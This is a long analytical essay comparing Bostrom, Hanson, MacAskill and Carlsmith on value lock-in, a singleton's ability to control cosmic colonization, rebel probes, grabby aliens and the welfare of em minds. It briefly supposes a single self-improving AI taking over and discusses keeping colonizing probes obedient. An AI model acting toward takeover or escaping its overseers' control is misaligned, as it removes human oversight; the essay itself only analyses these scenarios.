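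MacAskill's essay addresses a common objection to trying to improve the far future, that the effects of almost anything people do now will fade over time. He replies that past upheaval doesn't show that upheaval will continue. A roulette ball, for example, moves unpredictably for a while and then settles. People have had little control over the distant future because they die, can't choose their successors' values and can't build institutions that reliably carry out their wishes. He thinks advanced AI could remove all three limits. Society might also run out of major inventions, in which case new technology would no longer upset the existing order.

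MacAskill argues that rulers could start with only a brief hold on power. A world government that was secure for 10 years might use that time to secure the next 20, then use those to secure the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Doubling the length of each term isn't enough to make power permanent. If the government has a 10 per cent chance of losing power in every term, it has a 35 per cent chance of completing ten terms, or about 10,000 years, and a 12 per cent chance of completing twenty, or about 10 million years. This is far better than a constant yearly risk, but the chance of survival still falls towards zero. To have a chance of lasting forever, the government must also make each term safer than the last, quickly enough that the risks add up to a finite total.

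MacAskill is not confident that the developments he describes will happen. He expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future will be, mostly through causes other than human extinction or AI takeover. He cares more about whether values persist than about whether a particular regime does. For example, the American founders might shape the far future if a country with recognizably liberal values came to dominate the world, even if its government had changed completely. Bostrom needs a more specific kind of persistence, in which a singleton keeps protecting certain minds from competition whatever else changes.

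Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* reviews MacAskill's earlier book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), but some of its objections also apply to the essay. Hanson argues that immortality guarantees neither power nor stable values. Until recently, biologists thought individual bacteria were immortal, yet bacteria compete fiercely. Firms, cities and nations can outlive their members, but their values often change. Software doesn't age biologically, but it decays, and programmers keep changing what it does. Hanson thinks only one scenario in MacAskill's book comes close to permanent control. In that scenario, a single AI improves itself very rapidly and takes over, which he considers unlikely.

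The essay also relies on stored originals of the AI officials, which partly answer this, since no firm or city can consult its founders in that way. The originals would show whether the officials' values had changed, but not whether the institution's rules still achieved their purpose in circumstances the originals had never encountered.

One reader makes a more general case for stability in a comment on *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, MacAskill's summary of his essay. The reader argues that changes in technology, the economy and population cause much of the change in values and institutions, so both should change much more slowly once those other changes slow down.

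But selection can continue when nothing else is changing. Assadi suggested that many inefficient practices survive today because conditions change before selection can remove them. In a world without new inventions, selection would have enough time to favor the inspectorate that wrote impressive reports.

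## Could its rules hold across space and against outsiders?

Even a government that never decayed would have trouble ruling distant settlers. Nothing travels faster than light, so an order to a colony 1,000 light years away takes 1,000 years to arrive, and the centre waits at least another 1,000 to learn whether anyone obeyed. For fast minds, the delays would feel long even within the solar system. Light takes roughly 45 minutes to get from Earth to Jupiter, which an em running at a thousand times human speed would experience as a month. A reply from the nearest star would take more than 8,000 years of its experience. A singleton can't supervise settlers with delays this long, so it has to depend on what they already want and on loyal neighbours.

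### The race to the frontier

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models how settlers would behave if nobody restrained them. Probes called "seeds" land at "oases", such as stars, grow colonies there and launch more seeds. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so whoever lands first keeps it. Colonists have or develop different preferences, and each colony can act on its own. Hanson also assumes that technology has stopped improving, and he ignores differences in how hard oases are to defend.

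Eventually, the lineages at the frontier will be those with the highest average speed, counting both travel time and time spent at each stop. Lineages that spent time on projects that didn't help them expand, such as building concert halls, may still exist behind the frontier.

Selection also favors colonies that give up surplus offspring to spread faster. Suppose each frontier colony launches a million seeds and ten of them found new colonies. A variant could leave each oasis a little sooner, launch fewer seeds and still found more than one colony, so its descendants would become the new frontier. This continues until, on average, only one seed from each colony succeeds. Frontier colonists would also devote enormous resources to tougher seeds. If one ordinary seed in a trillion survived the trip, a seed that faced half the danger per light year would have a one-in-a-million chance, so it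 would be worth a million ordinary ones.

Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks, which represent resources that can't support rapid growth. These may include most starlight and most of the matter in stars, because the engineering needed to collect them would take too long to produce a benefit. Colonists who fall behind keep their ancestors' preferences and hurry to catch up, so few of them stay to build a lasting civilization. Assadi treats this kind of colonization as a possible evolutionary future, in which any goal other than reproduction might eventually disappear.

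Leisured minds might still live on the trunks. Hanson allows for slower waves of colonists who want different things, though he did not model them carefully. A second wave that left the same place and travelled at 79 per cent of the first wave's speed would cover about half as much volume in the same time. Its members would have plenty of starlight but would have to stop faster-growing neighbours from taking it.

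These results depend on the colonists' failure to coordinate. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) says that the mix of personalities among our descendants in space depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. In a mailing-list post, Hanson (2003) wrote that nobody can take over evolution in the long run "short of a unified control over the universe". This is very close to Bostrom's thesis. They differ more over how likely such control is.

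### Obedience built in before launch

Bostrom considers enforcement over cosmic distances fundamentally a technical problem. The increasingly strict checks he proposes would also apply to colonizers, so each would have to want to obey the singleton's basic laws and to pass that desire on to its offspring. The singleton could also postpone widespread colonization until it knew how to control the colonizers.

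Introducing stricter checks later does little about probes that have already left. If the singleton sends an update 1,000 years after launching a probe, the update needs another 1,000 years to catch up with a probe travelling at half the speed of light, or 99,000 years if the probe is travelling at 99 per cent of the speed of light. A probe that has stopped obeying the singleton would ignore the update anyway.

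Chasing defectors is harder still. Suppose a colony 1,000 light years out rebels and sends probes outward at half the speed of light. When the news reaches the centre, the rebels' frontier is already 1,500 light years away. Enforcers travelling at 60 per cent of the speed of light would need 15,000 years to catch it, and enforcers no faster than the rebels would never catch it. Loyal neighbours would hear sooner, and rebels deep inside settled space would find the nearby stars already occupied, but rebels at the frontier would have empty space ahead of them.

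If the rebels are also faster, they reach unclaimed stars on either side of them first and spread sideways along the frontier. Suppose loyal colonists expand as a sphere at a steady speed. Rebels who are faster by a fraction *ε* and break away when the sphere has radius *r*₀ will hold a circular cap of the frontier by the time the sphere reaches radius *r*. The angle from the centre of the cap to its edge, in radians, is √((1 + *ε*)² − 1) × ln(*r*/*r*₀). The table gives the rebels' share of the frontier at a radius of one billion light years.

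| Rebels' speed advantage | Share if they break away at 1,000 light years | Share if they break away at 100 million light years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 69% | 2.6% |
| 0.1 per cent | 9% | 0.3% |
| One part in a trillion | About one ten-billionth | About three trillionths |

An early rebellion is therefore much more dangerous than a late one, if the rebels gain noticeable speed by giving up everything else. The last row uses Shulman's estimate of how little speed a probe would lose by carrying instructions for happy lives, and at that level the rebels would gain very little. The figures assume that the loyal colonists never respond. They could match the rebels by burning more resources, but that would leave less for the good lives they had hoped to support.

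Early rebellions are so damaging that each colony's chance of rebelling has to be extremely low from the first launch. Suppose the singleton founds 10,000 colonies within 1,000 light years, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of ever rebelling. The chance of at least one rebellion is then about 1 per cent. At the same rate, 100 billion colonies across the galaxy would produce about 100,000 rebellions. To keep the chance of any rebellion in the galaxy to 1 per cent, each colony's chance of rebelling would have to be one in ten trillion. Engineers could test probes in simulations first, but they couldn't observe how a real colony behaves after a million years alone.

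The singleton could make its task easier by sending each probe further. A lineage that crosses a billion light years in hops of ten light years goes through 100 million generations, and obedience could fail in any of them. The forum post *Relativistic Colonization* summarizes an argument by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg that one solar system has enough material and energy to send a probe directly to every reachable galaxy. Each probe would then copy itself and send probes to every star in its galaxy. The singleton could inspect all the intergalactic probes before launch, and if rebels appeared later, loyal probes would already be on their way to the other galaxies.

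*Space races* contrasts this long-range plan, which has few generations, with Hanson's model, in which short hops give selection many generations to act. It adds that the plan is not designed for maximum speed, so competition among the colonists might lead them to do something else. A singleton without rivals could choose the slower plan. Hanson's essay *The Great Filter* suggests that competing colonists may also make increasingly long journeys, sending faster and riskier probes to reach virgin territory first.

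The singleton might lose less than one would expect by postponing colonization. In Hanson's model, if seeds face a constant danger per light year, frontier colonists don't launch any until growth at their oasis begins to slow. He infers that even colonists who cared only about staying ahead would probably not leave the solar system while economic growth was still accelerating. But the singleton would have to prevent every unauthorized launch in the meantime, since a single escaped seed could start the race. Its police would at least be working within the solar system, where messages take minutes or hours.

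### Attack and defence between stars

Rebels who escape are much less dangerous if they can't come back. If defending a star system takes few resources, the singleton loses whatever territory the rebels reach first but keeps its own. If attacking is easier than defending, it could eventually lose its own territory too.

However, easy defence protects rebels as well as loyal systems. To punish a rebel system the singleton has to attack it, so attack must be practical for the singleton but not for its enemies. Its greater size might make this possible. If attackers need 100 times the defender's resources, 1,000 loyal systems can retake one rebel system of the same size, while the rebels would have to become 100 times larger than the singleton to conquer it. But if the rebels held eleven systems by the time the loyal ones arrived, and could defend them together, retaking them would require 1,100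 loyal systems.

The case for defence rests mainly on distance, which increases the resources an attack requires and may give the defender a long warning. A defender that sees an attacker launch from ten light years away at half the speed of light has ten years to prepare before the weapons arrive. It could scatter dust in their path, and at that speed a collision with even a small grain would be violent.

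Faster weapons reduce this advantage. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, the same attack would arrive only about 37 days after the defender saw the launch. One kilogram at half the speed of light carries as much energy as a bomb of about three megatons, so structures too big to dodge would be in danger. An attacker who wanted to eliminate a rival, rather than take its star's resources, might also find a way to blow up the star or collapse it into a black hole.

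The balance also depends on how the owner plans to use a star. A colder universe would allow more computation, so a civilization might want to save energy for trillions of years, but it would have to defend its stores for all that time. If it used the energy sooner, it would get less from it but leave little to steal. These arguments all concern engineering that nobody has tried. Hanson's 1998 model can't settle the matter either, because it assumes that the first colonist to land keeps the oasis.

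### Civilizations from elsewhere

A singleton that kept control of all its settlers could still meet aliens who had never restrained themselves. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) estimates when this might happen. It calls a civilization "grabby" if it expands at a steady speed, visibly changes the volume of space it controls, and lasts until another grabby civilization displaces it.

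Their argument starts from humanity's early arrival. If life must pass *n* very unlikely steps to produce a civilization, its chance of doing so within a time *T* is proportional to *T*^*n*. Their middle estimate for *n* is 6, so a planet that stayed habitable ten times as long would be a million times as likely to produce one. About 95 per cent of stars last longer than the Sun, some of them roughly 2,000 times as long. On these assumptions, nearly all civilizations should appear long after today. Hanson and his co-authors explain our early arrival by proposing that grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe, so any civilization that finds itself in an empty region must have arisen early.

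Hanson and colleagues estimate the model's three parameters from different evidence. They use the history of life on Earth to estimate how many unlikely steps there were, and our own date to estimate how often grabby civilizations arise, assuming that our date is typical of when such civilizations start. The third parameter is the speed at which they expand. Slow aliens would leave huge, visibly altered regions in our sky, and astronomers see none. Very fast aliens would arrive soon after their light did, so few observers would see them coming. Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby civilizations expand at more than half the speed of light and already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe. They expect each to end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and think our descendants could meet one in about 200 million to 2 billion years.

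If these estimates are right, a singleton would lose little territory through Bostrom's delay, provided that it expanded quickly afterwards. Suppose its nearest grabby neighbour starts at the same time from 300 million light years away, and both expand at half the speed of light. If we ignore the expansion of the universe, they meet halfway after 300 million years. The singleton would lose 250,000 light years along that line, less than 0.2 per cent of its half, if it started a million years late. It would lose 50 million light years, a third of its half, if it started on time but expanded at half its neighbour's speed.

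The model leaves open whether civilizations fight or keep peaceful borders once they meet. A singleton that feared a fight might prepare for war only near its border. In *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, a 1998 mailing-list exchange, Hanson argued that even well-coordinated regions would fear falling behind their neighbours. Wei Dai asked whether this pressure would apply only at the borders, leaving the interiors relatively untouched. Hanson doubted the interiors would stay that way for very long, but said somebody would have to work out a model.

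The geometry supports Wei Dai's suggestion. In a sphere with a radius of 150 million light years, a border zone one million light years thick contains only about 2 per cent of the volume, so the other 98 per cent could be put to better uses. But the minds in the border zone would be the best armed in the civilization, and news of a rebellion there would take about 150 million years to reach the centre.

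Carlsmith doubts that a singleton would meet other civilizations. He thinks the most natural explanation for why we see no aliens is that life is extremely rare and the universe is very big, and he finds the reasoning behind the grabby aliens model elaborate by comparison. If he is right, a singleton would have to worry only about its own rebels. He accepts that if a restrained civilization did meet fully grown power-maximizers, it would lose to them or get caught in a wasteful arms race.

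Rarity explains the empty sky, but not why humans are so early. Someone who agrees with Carlsmith can attribute our early date to luck or reject part of the calculation that makes it look early. Hanson and his co-authors acknowledge that humans wouldn't look so early if there were fewer than three hard steps and no planet stayed habitable for more than 50 billion years. That limit could hold if stellar flares, for instance, make planets around small, long-lived stars hostile to life. They reply that this assumes advanced life must arise much as it did on Earth. But they estimate how common grabby civilizations are from a single date, our own, which is weak evidence for when a singleton would meet a rival.

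The empty sky may also be less informative than either side assumes. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines might expand without doing anything astronomers would notice. Hanson and his co-authors allow for this, and say that if alien regions look only subtly different, we can no longer infer from the sky how fast aliens expand. Hanson's 1998 paper suggested that a wave of colonists might have passed through this part of space long ago and left our solar system untouched. If so, other colonists could already be much closer than the 2021 estimates imply, and the singleton might have far less time to prepare.

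## Is a future shaped by selection worse than one under a single power?

Tracking every chip and vetting every settler would be expensive, and the power to do it could fall into the wrong hands. Whether anyone should attempt it depends partly on how bad the future would be otherwise. Suppose we score a future full of flourishing minds at 100, an empty one at 0 and permanent oppression at −50. If an attempt to build a singleton has a 60 per cent chance of leading to flourishing and a 40 per cent chance of oppression, it is worth 40 on average. Someone who thinks competition would leave the universe empty should therefore make the attempt, but someone who scores a competitive future at 70 should not, even if they accept Bostrom's whole argument that nothing else could control evolution.

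Hanson comes close to accepting that argument. In *On Evolved Values* (2021), he writes that the only way out he can see is to stop evolution or slow it drastically, which would require a strong government over the whole civilization. But he doesn't think the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks.

### What Bostrom would count as a loss

Bostrom doesn't object to machines replacing biological humans. He sees no fundamental moral difference between a mind that runs on neurons and one that runs on silicon. His outsourced economy, which he calls "uninhabited", would be worthless because nobody in it would be conscious, so its wealth would benefit no one.

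He calls the world of ceaseless work radically impoverished, which is a milder verdict. Someone who cares mainly about how lives feel might rate that world quite highly if the workers were cheerful, while someone who cares about friendship and art would not. The two scenarios therefore don't justify the same amount of control, since a person might reasonably risk tyranny to avoid an empty universe but not to avoid one filled with ceaseless work.

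Bostrom does not recommend building a singleton. He says that even if competition would be disastrous and only a singleton could prevent it, the question of which policies people should promote now is separate. A singleton would reduce some risks and increase others, such as the risk that an oppressive regime becomes global and permanent. The danger and the benefit both come from the lack of rivals, which would let an oppressive singleton maintain prisons for as long as a good one could support leisure.

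### What Hanson predicts and what he prefers

Hanson's writing about distant descendants is mostly forecast. In *This is the Dream Time* (2009), he predicts that most of them will live near subsistence unless strong central controls prevent it. If income doubled every century, it would grow by a factor of about 10^3000 in a million years, and he doubts that the 10^70 atoms in our galaxy could support that. He also says these descendants will be "basically happy", but gives no argument for this in the post.

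He also expects them to be more like our forager ancestors than like us. Foragers lived near subsistence too, and their behaviour mostly suited their surroundings. In our "dreamtime", wealth protects people from the consequences of their mistakes, so they can act on beliefs and values that don't help them survive or reproduce. On this view, human values have already changed a great deal, and Bostrom may be trying to preserve those of a brief, unusual period.

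*This is the Dream Time* counts both false beliefs and "non-adaptive values" as delusions, which hides a difference between them. Someone who takes a useless medicine because they think it works is mistaken about a fact, but someone who plays music knowing they will have fewer descendants as a result needn't be mistaken about anything. Selection might remove both habits, but it would correct an error only in the first case.

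In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson predicts that, with enough further evolution, our descendants will know that they simply value having more descendants. This explicit aim would guide them better through varied conditions than the confused mixture of habits and desires people have now. He calls this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows, although he has long been used to the idea that distant descendants will be weird. A world government wouldn't prevent it, because if the government decided who could reproduce, selection would favour whoever was best at influencing the government.

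Near the end of the post, he favors letting evolution continue. He thinks stopping it would work only until the civilization met aliens that hadn't stopped, and he fears that in the meantime the civilization would slowly rot while clinging to its old values. In *Staying Like Foragers*, he argues more generally that people have greatly over-regulated the things they feared, including nuclear technology, genetic engineering and AI. In the same post, he expects today's civilization to fall and groups like the Amish to build its replacements, but he sees a chance to save a lot of it and wants to explore how.

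Bostrom, too, would let evolution continue, but he would change which traits it favours. Hanson allows for something similar in a note added to *On Evolved Values*. He says there may be many possible equilibria, and in some of them the behaviour that maximizes reproduction might also serve other values, but he doubts that anyone could maintain the right conditions for very long. Their disagreement about steering evolution is therefore more about whether it would last than whether it would be good.

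### Do many poor lives add up?

Hanson's defence of a crowded, poor future relies on the choices of the minds in it. In his 1994 essay, he argues that falling wealth per copy would not be bad from the uploads' own point of view. By copying themselves, they would show that they preferred many poorer copies to one richer one, just as parents prefer the expense of children to a life of leisure. He has also said that it sounds good to him to add trillions of ems with lives worth living to the billions of humans who would exist anyway. One critic disagreed and said he would rather make lives better than have more of them.

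Whether a larger population makes up for its members' poverty depends on how far wages fall. In the earlier lawyer example, each copy cost $10,000 a year to run and thought life worth living on at least $12,000, and clients spent $100 billion a year in total. Suppose a lawyer's well-being is ln(wage / $12,000), which is zero when life is barely worth living.

| Wage | Number of lawyers | Well-being of each | Total well-being |
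|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 1 million | 2.1 | 2.1 million |
| $32,600 | 3.1 million | 1.0 | 3.1 million |
| $12,000 | 8.3 million | 0 | 0 |

Total well-being is highest at a wage of about $32,600, so even someone who cares only about that total would want copying to stop long before competition would stop it.

Selection might still make Hanson's claim true by changing the minds themselves. If the lawyers came to enjoy life on $10,000, which only covers their running costs, the trade would support 10 million of them and each would be glad to exist. Large numbers of poor lives are worth a lot if wages fall to the cost of hardware and the minds are happy at that wage, but very little if wages stop falling at the point where the minds hardly care whether they exist.

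The argument from choice also doesn't cover minds that never chose. In the same essay, Hanson warns that an upload who lost a single copy to pirates might end up with millions of copies tortured into slavery. He mentions that an experimenter might also use torture to reshape an upload's values, restarting from the same saved state each time. He doesn't advocate this and suspects nobody would need it, but he thinks someone would do it if it worked. Enough lives like these could make a competitive future worse than an empty one, and preventing them would take some kind of police.

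### Carlsmith on too much control and too little

Carlsmith thinks that both too much control and too little could ruin the future. To stop agents that want only power, a government might forbid anyone to create them, or limit reproduction and settlement in space. He compares this to Cronus, who in Greek myth ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. People who call for such control usually imagine their favourite version of it, but they might get a totalitarian state, or a merely stagnant one that keeps out newcomers, as the guilds did, and makes it hard to learn or explore.

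Carlsmith also doubts that a world of power-maximizing agents would be empty of value. He came to regret calling them locusts, because the word makes people think of pests. Their world might well contain consciousness, and might keep changing, like an ecosystem, instead of filling up with copies of one thing. He suggests we might feel about it as we do about wild nature, which many people think has both good and bad sides. It would still contain war and might contain a great deal of suffering.

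He still concludes that the best futures would probably require considerable limits on competition, at least among power maximizers. His conclusion only requires a terrible outcome from unlimited competition to be plausible enough that nobody should risk it. On the scale used above, a competitive world with an equal chance of being worth 60 or 0 is worth 30 on average, which is less than an attempt at control worth 40. But if the chance of oppression rose from 40 to 50 per cent, the attempt would be worth only 25. With estimates this uncertain, banning one dangerous kind of mind looks safer than controlling reproduction in general, unless enforcing the ban takes just as much surveillance.

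### Successors who feel nothing

Hanson's reasons for accepting poorer descendants apply only if those descendants are conscious and so can benefit from existing. Unconscious agents have no point of view from which poverty could be acceptable, and even a trillion of them would contain no happiness. Creating more ems also doesn't reduce the risk that none of them are conscious. If there is a 30 per cent chance that emulating a brain produces no experience, there is a 30 per cent chance that every em feels nothing, however many there are.

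In a 2016 Econlib post, Caplan accused Hanson of building *The Age of Em* on the unstated assumption that ems are just as human as we are. A commenter on a later post by Hanson, *More On Evolved Values*, asks what he expects people to want to reproduce. The commenter argues that nobody would be happy to have a million children if the children were mindless frogs.

Hanson could answer that our successors will probably have experiences. Scott Alexander, who feared that employers would make ems want nothing except work, wasn't sure what it would mean for such ems to be conscious. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson observes that Alexander seems to share the usual forager fondness for leisure. That fondness might explain a dislike of hard work, but not the worry that ems would have no use for their consciousness.

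*More On Evolved Values* is more reassuring, because in it Hanson partly withdraws his 2021 forecast. He compares the conscious mind to a press secretary who presents the rest of the mind to the world. Some hidden part of an agent might know that the agent only wants long-term influence, but its conscious mind would do better to profess other values that show which allies the agent supports. Agents with different allies would profess different values, so evolved minds might seem more like us than he had thought.

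This gives future minds a use for something like human consciousness, though a program might do the same job without feeling anything. Hanson also notes that the more closely others can monitor an agent's decisions, the less its professed values can differ from its real priorities. Digital minds might be much easier to monitor than people, which would reduce their need for the press secretary.

If our successors felt nothing, Hanson could still value them for being our descendants. He would then have to explain why their success was better than that of the pathogen in Bostrom's example, which proves fitter than mammals by killing them all. Or he could agree that an unconscious future would be a disaster and object only that a strong government would be unlikely to prevent it. His stated preference doesn't show which position he would take, because he was weighing the risk of a rotting civilization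 against descendants with strange values, who might still enjoy their lives.

### A permanent regime with the wrong values

Bostrom's view is hardest to defend if a singleton works as its founders intended and the founders were wrong. A world government founded in 1700 might well have protected slavery permanently. One founded today might fail to protect conscious minds while subsidizing programs that merely imitate enjoyment.

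In an essay from a series on otherness and control, Carlsmith examines Yudkowsky's argument that human value is fragile, which makes this danger look even worse. On this view, a future could keep nearly everything people care about, lose one element and be worth nothing. Without boredom, for example, minds might replay one perfect experience for eternity. The general worry is that two goals can agree in everyday life but lead to completely different worlds when somebody pursues each to the extreme.

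Yudkowsky mainly had AI systems in mind, but Carlsmith points out that the argument also applies to people. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with endless repeated bliss. Classical utilitarians, who want to maximize happiness, resemble negative utilitarians, who want to minimize suffering, in most ways. But with unlimited power, the classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while the negative utilitarians would prefer it empty. If value is that fragile, each group should dread a singleton run by the other. Taken to its limit, the argument implies that you should trust only your current self with the future, because even reading a book could change your mind.

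Carlsmith doesn't go that far. He thinks a great many people would create a much better future than an AI with an arbitrary goal would. Bostrom's singleton also needn't pursue any goal to the extreme. It could limit itself to enforcing a few background rules, and a mistake in those would probably do less damage than a mistake in a plan for the whole universe.

The inhabitants would still depend on whoever could change the rules. If the inhabitants could amend the constitution themselves, Hanson's forecast suggests that selection would favour those best at getting it amended for their own benefit. A constitution that nobody could amend would leave no way to correct the founders' mistakes. The founders might make only the protection of conscious minds permanent and leave everything else open to amendment, but they would first have to say which minds were conscious.

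Competition can also cause irreversible losses. Once every lineage that loved music has died out, there may be nobody left who wants to bring it back. But independent powers are likely to make different mistakes, so what one destroys may survive under another, whereas a singleton can make the same mistake everywhere at once. Founders who were unsure of their own values could reduce the damage by storing copies of many kinds of mind and setting aside resources to run them later, though a future tyrant could still delete the copies.
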